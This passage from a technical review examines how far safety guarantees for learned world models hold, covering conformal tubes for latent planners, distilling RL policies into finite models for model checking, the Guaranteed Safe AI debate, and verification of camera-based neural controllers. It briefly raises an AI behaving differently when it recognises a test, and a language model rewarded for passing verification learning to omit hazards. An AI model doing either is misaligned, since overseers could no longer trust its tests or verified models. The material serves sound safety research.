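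| Cube (arm moving a cube) | 10% | 10 | 1% | 99 | 100 steps, or 5 seconds |
| Rope (two arms holding a rope) | 40% | 10 | 4% | 24 | 25 steps, or 1.25 seconds |

After that time, the bound guarantees nothing about the run as a whole, even if every premise holds. To guarantee 90% safety over 100 steps, the budget per step would have to be 0.1%, which requires at least 999 calibration transitions. The team had tens of thousands for each task, so it had enough data, but the smaller budget would widen the tube. If the rope model's errors were Gaussian in all 24 dimensions, reducing the budget from 4% to 0.1% would widen the ellipsoid by only about 17%, but occasional large errors could make the increase much greater.

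### Testing the premises

Exchangeability is doubtful because the calibration transitions come from the expert runs that also supplied the training data, while the planner chooses its own actions. In the Cube task, the gripper has to stay below 9 cm. Without the constraint, the planner broke this limit in every run, which Nath and colleagues attribute to a tendency to lift the cube that the model learned in training. The safe planner therefore has to behave differently from the data that calibrated its error bound. The familiar region excludes unusual latent states, but not unusual actions in familiar states.

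Srinivasan and colleagues tried to account for this problem in an earlier method, which gives more weight to calibration points near the planned state. Their theorem for that method subtracts a term for the remaining difference between calibration and use. Calculating the term requires an assumption about how quickly the errors change from place to place. The theorem in *Pixels to Proofs* has no such term. When they used the earlier method to drive a simulated car outside its training region, the errors fell outside the ellipsoid at first and returned inside only as the method collected new data.

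Transitions from one trajectory are not independent either. Probabilities can still be added over the steps of a plan, however the errors depend on one another. The dependence does affect calibration, but the team could avoid this by using one transition per run, as Mootz and colleagues did with the hazards in their maze. For the rope, the team calibrated on 40,000 transitions from episodes averaging about 80 steps, so the data must come from roughly 500 episodes or more, and the 4% level needs only 24. The 24 would also have to be runs that the world model had not trained on, since its errors are probably smaller on familiar runs than on new ones.

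System level synthesis approximates the predictor, a neural network, by a linear function near the nominal trajectory. This adds an error that the ellipsoids do not include. If the network's second derivative is at most 4 and the state deviates from the trajectory by 0.1, the approximation can be wrong by up to ½ × 4 × 0.1² = 0.02. With a calibrated error of 0.05, the planner would need to allow for a total error of 0.07.

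The optimisation in *Robust Nonlinear Optimal Control via System Level Synthesis* (2023) includes a bound on this error. Fang and Chou leave the bound out of the solver that Nath and colleagues use, and note that including it would make the planner more conservative. The theorem assumes that the controller is correct for the linearised system, so it does not fully cover the nonlinear one. To save time, the planner also performs only one round of optimisation per step, without waiting for convergence.

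The premise about the ellipsoids is easier to satisfy. Cube and Rope use one fixed covariance matrix, so the ellipsoid is the same everywhere and the premise holds automatically. For Reacher, a network predicts a different ellipsoid for each state and action, and the theorem has to assume that the planned ellipsoid is large enough.

Staying in the latent safe set does not by itself imply physical safety, because the classifier can accept forbidden states. The theorem covers only the tube, so a complete guarantee would also have to account for the classifier's errors. Nath and colleagues divide the budget for prediction errors among the steps, but they calibrate the classifier at a single error level that they do not divide. If the classifier accepts 5% of forbidden states, adding that rate over a 20-step plan gives a bound of 100% on the chance of a miss.

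Even the 5% would apply only to forbidden states like those in the calibration images. The team sampled those states in a simulator, but a planner searching for an efficient route may more often choose states that the classifier wrongly accepts. The rope labels also depend on an estimate of how far the rope sags. If the encoder maps a safe state and an unsafe state to the same latent state, no classifier on the latent state can tell them apart.

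Nath and colleagues do not prove recursive feasibility. Their planner's objective favors plans that end near the goal, but the planner has no terminal set in which a known controller keeps the system safe. Adding a standard proof would be difficult. The tubes in system level synthesis change shape from plan to plan, and *Robust Optimal Control for Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Uncertainties* (2023) notes that the usual methods do not readily apply to such flexible tubes. Conformal bounds can also change as the system runs, and *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes recursive feasibility in that setting as an open problem in general.

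Partial solutions exist for hand-specified states. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) gives a proof for planners that always plan to the same end time, so each new plan is shorter than the last. *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023) learns the disturbance set from data and guarantees that if a plan exists now, one will exist at the next step with high probability.

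### Results by task

The safety experiments used 35 random starts and goals per task, all in simulation. In Reacher, the arm's second joint had to avoid a range of angles at which the arm folds back on itself. In Cube, the gripper had to stay below 9 cm, and in Rope, two arms had to carry a rope over a bump. Each cell in the table shows the share of runs that were safe, followed by the share that were safe and reached the goal.

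| Method | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with tubes | 100% / 100% | 94% / 94% | 100% / 89% |
| Same constraints without tubes | 100% / 97% | 31% / 28% | 69% / 61% |
| Latent reachability filter | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 37% / 37% |
| Penalty for leaving recorded safe states | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 57% / 57% |
| No safety constraint | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 54% / 54% |

The first two rows differ only in whether the planner uses tubes. The tubes made a large difference for Cube and Rope, where a small prediction error can cause a plan that only just satisfies the constraint to break it. Reacher is a weak test of the tubes, because the planner was safe without them. The familiar region had no clear benefit on its own. Without tubes, removing it lowered the share of safe runs from 31% to 25% for Cube but raised it from 69% to 78% for Rope.

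The reachability filter is the team's own version of Nakamura and colleagues' method, trained on a different world model. It did poorly on two tasks, but this doesn't show that every latent reachability filter would.

These results are better than the theorem guarantees. The rope planner had no violations, although its budget allows a 40% chance of leaving the tube during a single plan. Leaving the tube is not always a violation, and the ellipsoids may be larger than most errors require. The sample is also small, so no violations in 35 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%, and the two violations in Cube are compatible with a rate of up to about 17%.

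Planning took 0.36 seconds per step for Reacher and Cube and 0.65 seconds for Rope. The training data for these tasks was recorded at 20 to 50 steps per second, so the planner is too slow to control a robot at that rate. Planning without the tubes was at most about 10% faster, so they account for little of this time.

The team also ran the rope task on two real robot arms. Using only camera images, the planner stretched the rope to match a goal image after 40 planning steps, and in another trial it moved the rope forward. These runs used the nominal planner, with no tubes or safety constraints, so they show that the world model can guide real arms but do not test the safety method.

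*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested its tubes on a small physical wheeled robot that steers by camera. The robot stayed inside the tubes and avoided the obstacles. However, the method keeps a hand-specified state with known dynamics and learns only how the images relate to that state. An engineer can therefore write the obstacle constraint in terms of the robot's position, without a learned classifier for the failure set.

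## Model checking a finite model learned from data

A planner that uses tubes bounds the prediction error along one plan. A model checker accounts for every run that a finite model can produce, so it can calculate, for example, how likely a robot is to reach its charger without hitting anything. It needs a finite list of states and a probability for every transition. The shields with the strongest guarantees also need such a list, which a person has to supply. Researchers in Brussels and Antwerp have tried to learn the list from data instead and to bound the resulting error.

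### How a model checker calculates a probability

A probabilistic model checker takes a finite MDP, labels such as "unsafe" or "goal" for its states, and a logical formula. For instance, the formula ¬unsafe U goal, where U stands for "until", describes runs that reach the goal without passing through an unsafe state. PRISM, Storm and Modest are well-known probabilistic model checkers.

Suppose a cart with a fixed policy is always in one of four states. From "far", it moves to "near" or "parked" with probability 50% each. From "near", it returns to "far" with probability 60%, parks with probability 30% and touches the wall with probability 10%. A run ends when the cart parks or touches the wall. If x and y are the probabilities of eventually touching the wall from "far" and "near", then

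x = 0.5y and y = 0.6x + 0.1.

The solution is x = 1/14 and y = 1/7, so a cart that starts far from the wall touches it in about 7% of runs.

For larger models, checkers often use value iteration, which assigns 1 to the wall and 0 to every other state, then repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of its possible successors. If the policy is not fixed, the checker can pick the most dangerous action in every state to find the worst case, or the least dangerous one to find the safest policy.

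The result covers runs that nobody has observed, but it holds for the real cart only if the four states and five probabilities describe the cart correctly.

### When a small model can replace a large one

Merging bisimilar states changes none of these answers. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and rewards, and if each action has the same probability of leading from either one to any given group of bisimilar states. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from the video game *Asteroids*, where the colours of the asteroids vary at random but do not affect play. Two screens that differ only in colour are bisimilar, so an encoder can safely merge them. Two carts that are 1 m from a wall at different speeds are not bisimilar, because the same braking stops only one of them before the wall.

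If every fiber contains only bisimilar states, a model checker gets the same answer from the small model as from the large one. But exact bisimulation treats two states as different even if a single probability differs by one part in a million, so a learned model will almost never meet this condition.

A bisimulation metric measures how far two states are from being bisimilar. In the version for safety properties, states with different labels are at distance 1. For states with the same labels, the distance is the discount factor γ times the Wasserstein distance between their next-state distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the least total movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other. Suppose an action leads to failure with probability 2% from one state and 5% from another, and otherwise to the same safe state. Turning one distribution into the other means moving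 3% of the probability over a distance of 1, so with γ = 0.99 the two states are 0.99 × 0.03 ≈ 0.03 apart.

If we discount failure probabilities like the costs in a constrained MDP, they differ between two states by at most this distance. Discounting amounts to assuming that every step has a 1 − γ chance of being the last. With γ = 0.99, a run lasts 100 steps on average, and a failure that is certain to happen after 500 steps counts as a failure probability of less than 1%. The resulting guarantees are therefore weak for long runs.

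### Bounding the error with two training losses

Nobody can calculate a bisimulation metric directly for a machine with continuous states and unknown dynamics. Gelada and colleagues showed that two quantities a network can minimise during training are enough to bound the error. The reward loss L_R is the difference between the real reward and the reward the latent model predicts. The transition loss L_P is the Wasserstein distance between the latent states that actually come next and the ones the model predicts. If Q is the expected discounted reward in the real environment and Q̄ is the same quantity in the latent model, then

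|Q − Q̄| ≤ (L_R + γ K L_P) / (1 − γ),

where the smoothness constant K limits how much the latent value can change per unit of latent distance.

For a probability of failure, the reward loss drops out if the encoder preserves the labels. With a transition loss of 0.001, a discount of 0.99 and K = 1, the error is at most

0.99 × 1 × 0.001 / 0.01 ≈ 0.1.

If model checking gives a 3% probability of failure, the true probability could therefore be as high as 13%. A small error at each step adds up over roughly 100 steps, as in the accuracy condition for shields on DreamerV3.

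When both losses are zero in every state, the encoder cannot merge two states with different values. This is an advantage over training on prediction alone, because an encoder that maps every image to the same vector still has a high reward loss unless the reward never changes. However, the losses only preserve information that affects the reward, so the encoder may drop a hazard that the reward does not depend on.

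The bound above uses the largest loss over all states and actions, which nobody can measure in a large environment. Gelada and colleagues therefore prove a second bound that uses the average loss over the states a policy visits, but it limits only the average error over those states. For two states that share a latent state, the limit on the difference between their values grows in inverse proportion to how often the policy visits them. With the numbers above, if the policy spends 1% of its time in each, this limit is 0.099 × (100 + 100) ≈ 20. A good policy rarely visits dangerous states, so the bound is loosest when a dangerous state is merged with a safe one.

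Gelada and colleagues wanted better representations for reinforcement learning and did not test safety. Their method recovered the simple structure behind the images of a synthetic environment and improved scores on Atari games when they added it to an existing agent. They assumed a deterministic environment to make the Wasserstein distance easy to calculate.

### Distilling a policy into a finite model

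Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, turned this theory into a way of verifying trained policies. They start with a policy from ordinary deep reinforcement learning and proceed as follows:

1. They run the policy and record the states, actions and rewards.
2. They train an encoder that turns each state into a short string of bits, and a network that predicts the probabilities of the next string. Nine bits give 512 latent states and 16 bits give 65,536, few enough for a model checker.
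3. They train a second policy that reads only the bits and imitates the original. This step is called distillation.
4. They run the distilled policy in the real environment to measure the two losses.
5. A model checker can then calculate the probability of failure for the distilled policy in the finite model.

The encoder and predictor form a variational autoencoder, so the method is called VAE-MDP. Delgrange and colleagues reserve some of the bits for labels and copy the true labels into them. The encoder therefore cannot merge a state labelled "unsafe" with one labelled "safe". It can still merge a state where a cart is about to crash with one where it is not, because both are labelled "safe" until the cart touches the wall.

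Copying the labels requires a correct label for every state the machine enters. This was easy in the experiments because the method learned its finite state space from a hand-specified one, in which each state was a list of two to eight numbers such as a position and an angle. A robot working from camera images would need a classifier to supply the labels.

The theory also assumes ergodicity, which means that under every policy the system eventually settles into one long-run pattern of state visits, regardless of where it started. Tasks that restart after each episode satisfy this condition, but a task in which a robot can break and stay broken does not, unless someone repairs the robot and returns it to the start.

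### Estimating the loss from samples

To estimate the transition loss, Delgrange and colleagues record which latent state comes next at each step and look up the probability p that the model gave it. The estimate is the average of 1 − p. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimates of both losses are within ε of their expected values with probability at least 1 − δ after

T ≥ ln(4/δ) / (2ε²)

steps. In their experiments ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.005, which requires about 33,400 steps. Verifying a loss of around 0.001 calls for an ε at least ten times smaller, and so for more than 3 million steps. Hoeffding's inequality also needs independent samples, whereas consecutive steps of a run are usually similar.

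The estimate can be much higher than the true loss. If the next state depends on a fair coin flip and the model gives each outcome 50%, the model is perfect but the estimate is 0.5. The estimate is conservative because on average it never understates the loss, but it can make a good model look useless.

Even the true loss is hard to reduce, because dividing a continuous space into cells makes predictable motion look random. Suppose a cart moves 1 cm per step and each latent state covers 10 cm of track. The cart leaves its cell on one step in ten, but the latent state does not show where in the cell the cart is. The model can do no better than predict a 10% chance of leaving at every step. This prediction is off by 0.1 on nine steps and by 0.9 on the tenth, which gives an average loss of 0.18 and a bound of about 18 on the error in a probability. To reduce the loss to 0.001, the cart would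 have to take about 2,000 steps to cross each cell.

### What the average leaves out

A transition loss of 0.001 can mean that the model is slightly wrong at every step, or that it is perfect on 999 steps and completely wrong on the thousandth. The theorem does not distinguish between these cases, even though the one step the model gets wrong may be the step on which the robot hits something.

The average also covers all the states that the distilled policy visits, but an engineer usually wants the probability of failure from the start of a run. If the starting state accounts for 1% of all steps, the error there could be 100 times the average, so a bound of 0.1 on the average gives no useful limit on the error at the starting state.

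Delgrange and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only for the distilled policy. The original policy may choose different actions and reach other states. As with tests of expected cost, a retrained policy needs a new estimate, and so does a safer policy found by the model checker. A new estimate is also needed if the environment changes, for example if the floor becomes slippery.

### Wasserstein auto-encoded MDPs and their results

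The 2021 method was hard to train. Without special measures, the encoder tended to use only a few of its latent states, and in one run on a cart-pole task it ended up using two. The method also minimised a substitute for the transition loss and predicted each bit independently. Suppose a system moves to the goal or to an unsafe state with probability 50% each. A model with independent bits for "goal" and "unsafe" then assigns 25% to a state that is both and 25% to a state that is neither.

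Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, remove this error by predicting each bit from the ones before it. They also include the losses from the theorem directly in the training objective. Distillation became up to ten times faster, and the distilled policies performed about as well as the originals. Policies that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for some simulated robots, remained hard to distil.

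They then used value iteration to calculate discounted failure probabilities in the finite models. For the cart and pole and for the lunar lander, failure meant reaching an unsafe position or angle. For the mountain car and the acrobot (a two-link pendulum), it meant missing the goal, and for the pendulum, it meant not settling in a safe region. The last column shows the result of applying the theorem to the measured losses at a discount of 0.99.

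| Task | Latent states | Estimated transition loss | Failure probability in the model | Bound on the average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 512 | 0.40 | 3.2% | 40 |
| Mountain car | 1,024 | 0.38 | 0% | 38 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 0.2% | 64 |
| Lunar lander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 7.0% | 13 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 3.5% | 53 |

An error in a probability cannot exceed 1, so none of these bounds is informative. Even for the lunar lander, the bound falls below 1 only at discounts under about 0.88, which corresponds to runs of about nine steps.

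The models are probably much better than the bounds imply. Delgrange and colleagues compared the discounted reward the model predicted from the start with the reward the distilled policy earned. The differences ranged from 0.04 to 4.3, while the theory's scaling of rewards allows totals from −50 to 50. This is encouraging evidence about the reward, but it does not verify the failure probabilities.

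Testing works better for one fixed policy and one kind of failure. The 33,400 steps used to estimate the loss would cover about 334 runs of 100 steps. By Hoeffding's inequality, counting failures in 334 independent runs estimates the failure probability to within about 9 percentage points at the same confidence level, without a latent model. The finite model is more useful when engineers want to check many properties, including ones they think of later, or to see which sequences of events lead to failure.

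### Foundation world models

Later work extends the approach. *The Wasserstein Believer* (2024) presents a method for learning to update beliefs in partially observable environments, and *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2025) shows how to combine policies for separate parts of a task. *Deep SPI* (2026) covers safe policy improvement, where an agent adopts a new policy only if it is no worse than the old one under every model that fits the data. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) notes that deep reinforcement learning now has theorems of this kind but lacks practical algorithms that use the world model to act.

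The same paper proposes keeping a verifiable model inside an agent throughout its life. The agent would learn its state space from observations, and a verifier would repeatedly check both the policy and the model's accuracy. Delgrange's example is a warehouse delivery robot that discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. The world model predicts the shortcut is safe, but it has no data on the forklifts there. The verifier would have to mark the route as uncertified until the robot collected enough data.

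When the robot meets something new, such as a blocked corridor, a large language model would write a small world model as a PRISM program. A model checker would test the program against the specification and return any counterexamples, and the language model would revise the program. The state space is learned in familiar situations and written by the language model in new ones, with automatic checks in both.

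The model checker tests a plan only against the program, so if the language model leaves out the forklifts, the plan passes. Delgrange also suggests rewarding the language model when verification succeeds, which could teach it to leave out hazards unless the reward also depends on how well the program predicts new data.

The paper sets out a research agenda and has no experiments. Delgrange writes that current estimates of the abstraction error are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored state space. Other open problems are inconsistent programs, slow verification and errors that grow as the model and the specification change.

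### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that tests cannot cover every situation an advanced AI system will meet, and that a system might behave differently when it recognises a test. They therefore propose that developers provide a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that bounds the probability of breaking the specification in that model. The AI could remain a black box, as long as the verifier checks it or its outputs.

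They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Source of the state space |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions remain implicit in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Learned |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against models that people made | Learned and partly checked |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Written or learned, then checked by people |
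| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physics | Written or learned, then checked by proof |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world | Not needed |

Dreamer's world model would be at level 1. Dalrymple and colleagues want engineers to write the model by hand where feasible, as engineers already do for aircraft controllers. For more complex settings, they expect machine learning to produce it, for example by having language models write programs that people can read and audit. They accept a learned state space but want it checked by people or by proofs before anyone relies on it. Delgrange's agent would update and check its own state space as it goes.

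A system can have a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. When people are too complex to predict, the model can list their possible behaviours without assigning probabilities, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe under all of them. A classical shield for a water tank treats the outflow in the same way.

### Does the world model only move the problem?

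Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the main objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. A proof relative to a world model has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches the real world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather work out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, also urges extreme scepticism about claims that formal verification will soon provide strong guarantees against major AI threats.

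Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit.

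They also argue that an AI capable of carrying out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks because a safety proof has to cover everything the AI might do, while a dangerous plan needs accurate predictions only about its own steps. The AI's predictions could also be accurate but in a form that people can't audit.

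Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model does not have to be exact, but it must be a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows for everything the real system can do. A model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is imprecise, but it can still support a proof. Ammann argues that the programme deserves serious investment, but does not claim that it is certain to succeed.

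In a comment on that reply, Hatfield-Dodds rejects the idea that useful over-approximations are feasible for these systems, calls the programme "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. Another commenter asks how anyone would write a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Others think the "vaporware" label is unfair less than a year after the paper appeared, and point to funded projects that should test the idea.

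Both sides have evidence from simpler systems. The controller that lifts the pan of wax without a thermometer uses the kind of over-approximation Ammann describes, assuming only a range of warming rates. It works because an engineer knew that temperature mattered and could measure the range. For finite models learned from data, the bounds of 13 to 64 on an error in a probability support Hatfield-Dodds. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, defends a use that avoids the difficulty, in which a DNA synthesiser would make only sequences approved by a biosafety board. No model would have to predict which sequences are dangerous, but ensuring that nobody can bypass the check would still require a model of the machine and of possible attacks on it.

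The prospects for the verifier have improved more than those for the world model. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues hoped AI would take over much of the work of writing formal proofs, and AI systems now produce long computer-checked proofs of difficult theorems. A better prover can establish more facts about a given model, but it cannot detect a forklift that the model leaves out. In 2026, Delgrange still considers it future work to keep a learned abstraction accurate as the agent and its surroundings change.

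## Verifying neural network controllers that see through a camera

Model checking analyses a model of the agent and its surroundings, whereas neural network verification analyses the network that controls the agent. It proves statements of the form "for every input in this set, the output lies in that set". The proof can cover infinitely many inputs, but it is only useful if the input set corresponds to situations the agent will encounter. Such a set is easy to define when the inputs are distances and speeds, but very hard to define when they are pixels.

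### How a verifier bounds a network

Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A small network that feeds x into one ReLU and −x into another, then adds the results, outputs |x|. For x between −1 and 1, each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts the sum between 0 and 2. This bound is sound but loose, because the two ReLUs are never positive at the same time. If the verifier splits the inputs at zero, one ReLU always outputs zero in each half, and the bound tightens to between 0 and 1.

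The computation needed for splitting grows quickly, since a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of "on" and "off". *Reluplex* (2017) extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, with rules that try to repair a violated ReLU before splitting on it. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others.

The test case was ACAS Xu, a system under development that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 GB and were considering replacing it with 45 small networks totalling less than 3 MB. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its relative heading and the two speeds. It scores five possible advisories, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

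Because the inputs are physical quantities, a box of inputs is a set of real encounters. For example, one box might contain every encounter in which the other aircraft is 1,500 to 2,000 feet away and within 3 degrees of straight ahead. *Reluplex* proved that all 42 networks it tested never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. Another property held for 41 networks, after about 110 hours of computation, but the solver timed out on four. A third failed on 35 of 36 networks, although the developers later judged that behaviour acceptable. The solver used floating-point arithmetic, and according to the paper, its checks on rounding error do not guarantee soundness.

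### From one output to a whole flight

One correct advisory does not guarantee that two aircraft will miss each other, because the outcome also depends on how the aircraft move and what the networks advise later. A closed-loop proof therefore has to alternate between analyzing the networks and analyzing the dynamics.

Suppose a network drives a cart towards a wall and, ten times a second, sets its speed to half the remaining distance per second. The cart starts between 1.00 and 1.10 m away, so its initial speed is between 0.50 and 0.55 m/s. Interval arithmetic combines the smallest distance with the highest speed and the largest distance with the lowest, so after one step it gives a range of 0.945 to 1.050 m, which is 10.5 cm wide instead of the initial 10 cm. The true range shrinks to 9.5 cm, because the cart drives more slowly if it starts nearer the wall. After 20 steps, the calculated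 range is about 27 cm wide and the true one less than 4 cm. Much of the effort in closed-loop verification goes into limiting this growth.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from near collisions, defined as two aircraft at the same altitude coming within 500 feet of each other. They divided these states into small cells, calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and ran the networks to see which of those positions would produce the required advisory. They rounded the state to a grid before each run, which left finitely many inputs to check. If the search reached a starting distance of more than 60,760 feet, they had found a complete path to a near collision.

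They assumed that sensors were perfect, that the aircraft obeyed every advisory immediately, and that the other aircraft flew straight at constant speed. They still found near collisions, and refined the grid until the original networks failed as well. They could prove the rounded system safe only under stricter assumptions about the aircraft's own speed. The networks were an early prototype, so the result does not apply to later versions of the system, but it shows that a network can pass many tests of single advisories and still steer an aircraft into danger.

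### What changes when the input is an image

A verifier can also prove how a controller responds to every image whose pixel values are all close to those of a given photograph, for instance that it brakes even if each pixel's brightness changes by up to 5%. Such a proof covers small disturbances such as sensor noise, but not the same scene from 10 cm closer, because a dark obstacle that shifts by one pixel can turn a white pixel black.

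A larger box contains the shifted image, but the camera could not produce almost any of the other images in it. Suppose the edge of the obstacle can fall anywhere along a row of 10 pixels. The camera can then produce 11 black-and-white patterns in that row, while the box contains all 1,024, along with every shade of grey in between. If the controller brakes correctly for the 11 real patterns but not for some of the others, the verifier cannot prove that the controller is safe.

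Ideally, an engineer would give the verifier only the images that correspond to a set of physical states, but no formula maps a car's position to the pixels of a photograph. A proof that covers a range of values for each pixel is still correct, but it isn't about the physical situations that matter. Researchers mainly address this by either bounding the error of the system that interprets the image or training a network to generate the image from the physical state.

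### Perception contracts

Many controllers first estimate a physical quantity from the image, such as the distance to an obstacle, and then act on the estimate. A perception contract specifies which estimates are possible in each true state, so the verifier never needs to analyse an image. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) requires that the contract include every estimate the real perception system produces, at least in part of the environment, and that the machine stay in its safe set under every estimate the contract allows.

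Suppose a cart has a top speed of 3 m/s and needs 2.25 m to stop, and the contract limits the error in the estimated distance to 0.2 m. A controller that brakes at an estimated distance of 2.45 m is then safe, ignoring the delay between images. If low sun makes a wall 2 m away appear to be 3 m away, the contract fails and the cart hits the wall.

Engineers can use established methods to prove that a controller is safe when errors in the state estimated from camera images stay within given bounds. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025), for example, checks the controller against the worst sequence of estimation errors. It is harder to prove that the perception system keeps its errors within those bounds. Researchers have derived such bounds, called contracts, from data for lane keeping and automated landing, but *Correcting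 Learning-based Perception for Safety* notes that researchers check only empirically whether the perception system conforms to them. If 3,000 independent test images contain no violation, up to 0.1% of images could still violate the contract, at 95% confidence. For a camera that takes 20 images a second, that could mean an average of one violation every 50 seconds.

Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learn an inverse contract, which takes an estimate and returns a set that contains the true value with high probability. A controller that used this set landed a real quadcopter safely, while one that relied on the estimate alone failed. Because the contract is learned and probabilistic, it does not provide the worst-case bound that a classical proof needs.

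### Generating the image from the physical state

The second repair replaces the camera with an image generator. The generator is also a neural network, so the verifier can analyse it. Early versions used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a state and a vector of random noise into an image. The noise has no physical meaning, but the verifier must still choose a range for it. A wide range adds images that no camera would produce, which enlarges the calculated set of future states.

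*Deterministic World Models for Closed-loop Reachability Analysis* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes the noise input, so the generator produces a 96-by-96 greyscale image from the physical state alone. The paper calls this generator a world model, although it has no encoder and known equations supply the dynamics. Starting from a box of states, the verifier bounds the images the generator can produce, then the actions the controller can take on those images, then the next states. Repeating these steps gives a tube of states that contains every run from that box in which the controller sees generated images.

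A few physical variables cannot determine every pixel of a background, so the training concentrates on pixels that affect the controller. The method finds them by covering one patch of an image at a time and measuring how much the controller's action changes. A second loss penalises differences between the controller's actions on the generated and original images. In a task where a car has to climb out of a valley, this loss reduced the largest measured gap between runs with generated and original images from 0.10 to 0.003. It also ties the generator to one controller, so a retrained controller may need a new generator.

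To verify a whole set of starting states, the verifier divides the set into boxes and tries to decide whether the controller meets its specification from each box. It splits any box it cannot decide, until time runs out. In a cart-and-pole task with four variables, halving every variable at each split left 21.88% of the starting set undecided after 800 seconds, while a new splitting rule left 8.18%. Both results use the same world model, so the improvement comes entirely from the splitting rule. Part of the improvement reflects a weak baseline, however, because splitting only the widest variable left 17.94% undecided.

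The new rule splits on the variable that most affects the controller's actions over the run. For example, a single image does not show the cart's speed, but that speed determines where the cart will be in the next image. The new rule split on speed 34% of the time. A rule based only on the safety property split on it 6% of the time and left 63% of the starting set undecided.

On a braking task with four variables, the method left 55.55% of the starting set undecided. Geng and colleagues also measured how much wider the calculated tubes were than tubes based on sampled runs. On average, the image generator and controller accounted for 67% to 78% of the excess width, depending on the task, and the equations of motion accounted for the rest. The camera is therefore the main obstacle, even after the team replaced it with a network that the verifier can analyse.

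### What the different versions prove about the camera

The verifier's tube contains every run with generated images, but runs with the original camera can leave it. *New preprint*, an announcement from the team's laboratory at the University of Florida, reports that the first version of the work transferred its guarantees to the real image-based system.

One version of the paper uses conformal calibration for this step. The team runs the original system from randomly chosen starting states and records the greatest distance each run strays outside its tube. They then widen every tube by a distance based on these records. A new run from the same distribution of starting states stays inside its widened tube with probability at least 95%.

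| Task | Runs inside the original tube | Runs inside the widened tube | Growth in the tube's area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 44% | 94% | 1.9 times |
| Mountain car | 49% | 95% | 7 times |
| Pendulum | 37% | 93% | 2.2 times |
| Braking | 100% | 100% | None |

In three of the four tasks, more than half the runs left the tube (second column), so the proof alone was a poor guide to how the original system behaves. Some results in the third column are slightly below 95% because the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets.

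The guarantee also covers only 0.4 seconds (20 steps of 0.02 seconds), or 0.2 seconds for braking. It is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over starting states rather than for each one. If 5% of starting states lead to a crash, the tubes could be wrong about every one of them without violating the theorem. The experiments were more reassuring, because every box that the verifier certified as safe was safe when the team simulated the original system. That system was a simulator, so the experiments did not involve a physical camera.

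The latest version of the paper, which contains the new splitting rule, makes a weaker claim. Its certificates hold only for the system with generated images, and Geng and colleagues leave the transfer to the real system for future work. The fall from 21.88% to 8.18% therefore shows progress in analysing the system with generated images, not in certifying the behaviour of a cart with a real camera.

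### Images that vary with the light

A deterministic generator produces one image for each state, but a real camera 20 m from an obstacle produces different images at noon and at dusk. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) restores this variation without returning to noise inputs that have no physical meaning. Its generator takes the physical state, which determines the geometry of the scene, and a few numbers representing physical conditions such as lighting, which adjust the scene's appearance. An engineer can therefore describe the range of conditions that a box of these numbers covers.

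Verification allows the conditions to change at every step, so the proof also covers light that flickers 20 times a second. The analysis is therefore more conservative than necessary, but still sound. This generator trains only on images, while the deterministic one also trains on the controller's actions.

In the main test, a simulated car must stop before it reaches an obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32 image, and a second network controls the brakes using this estimate and the true speed. The starting states cover distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, divided into 10,000 cells.

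| Image generator | Verifier | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
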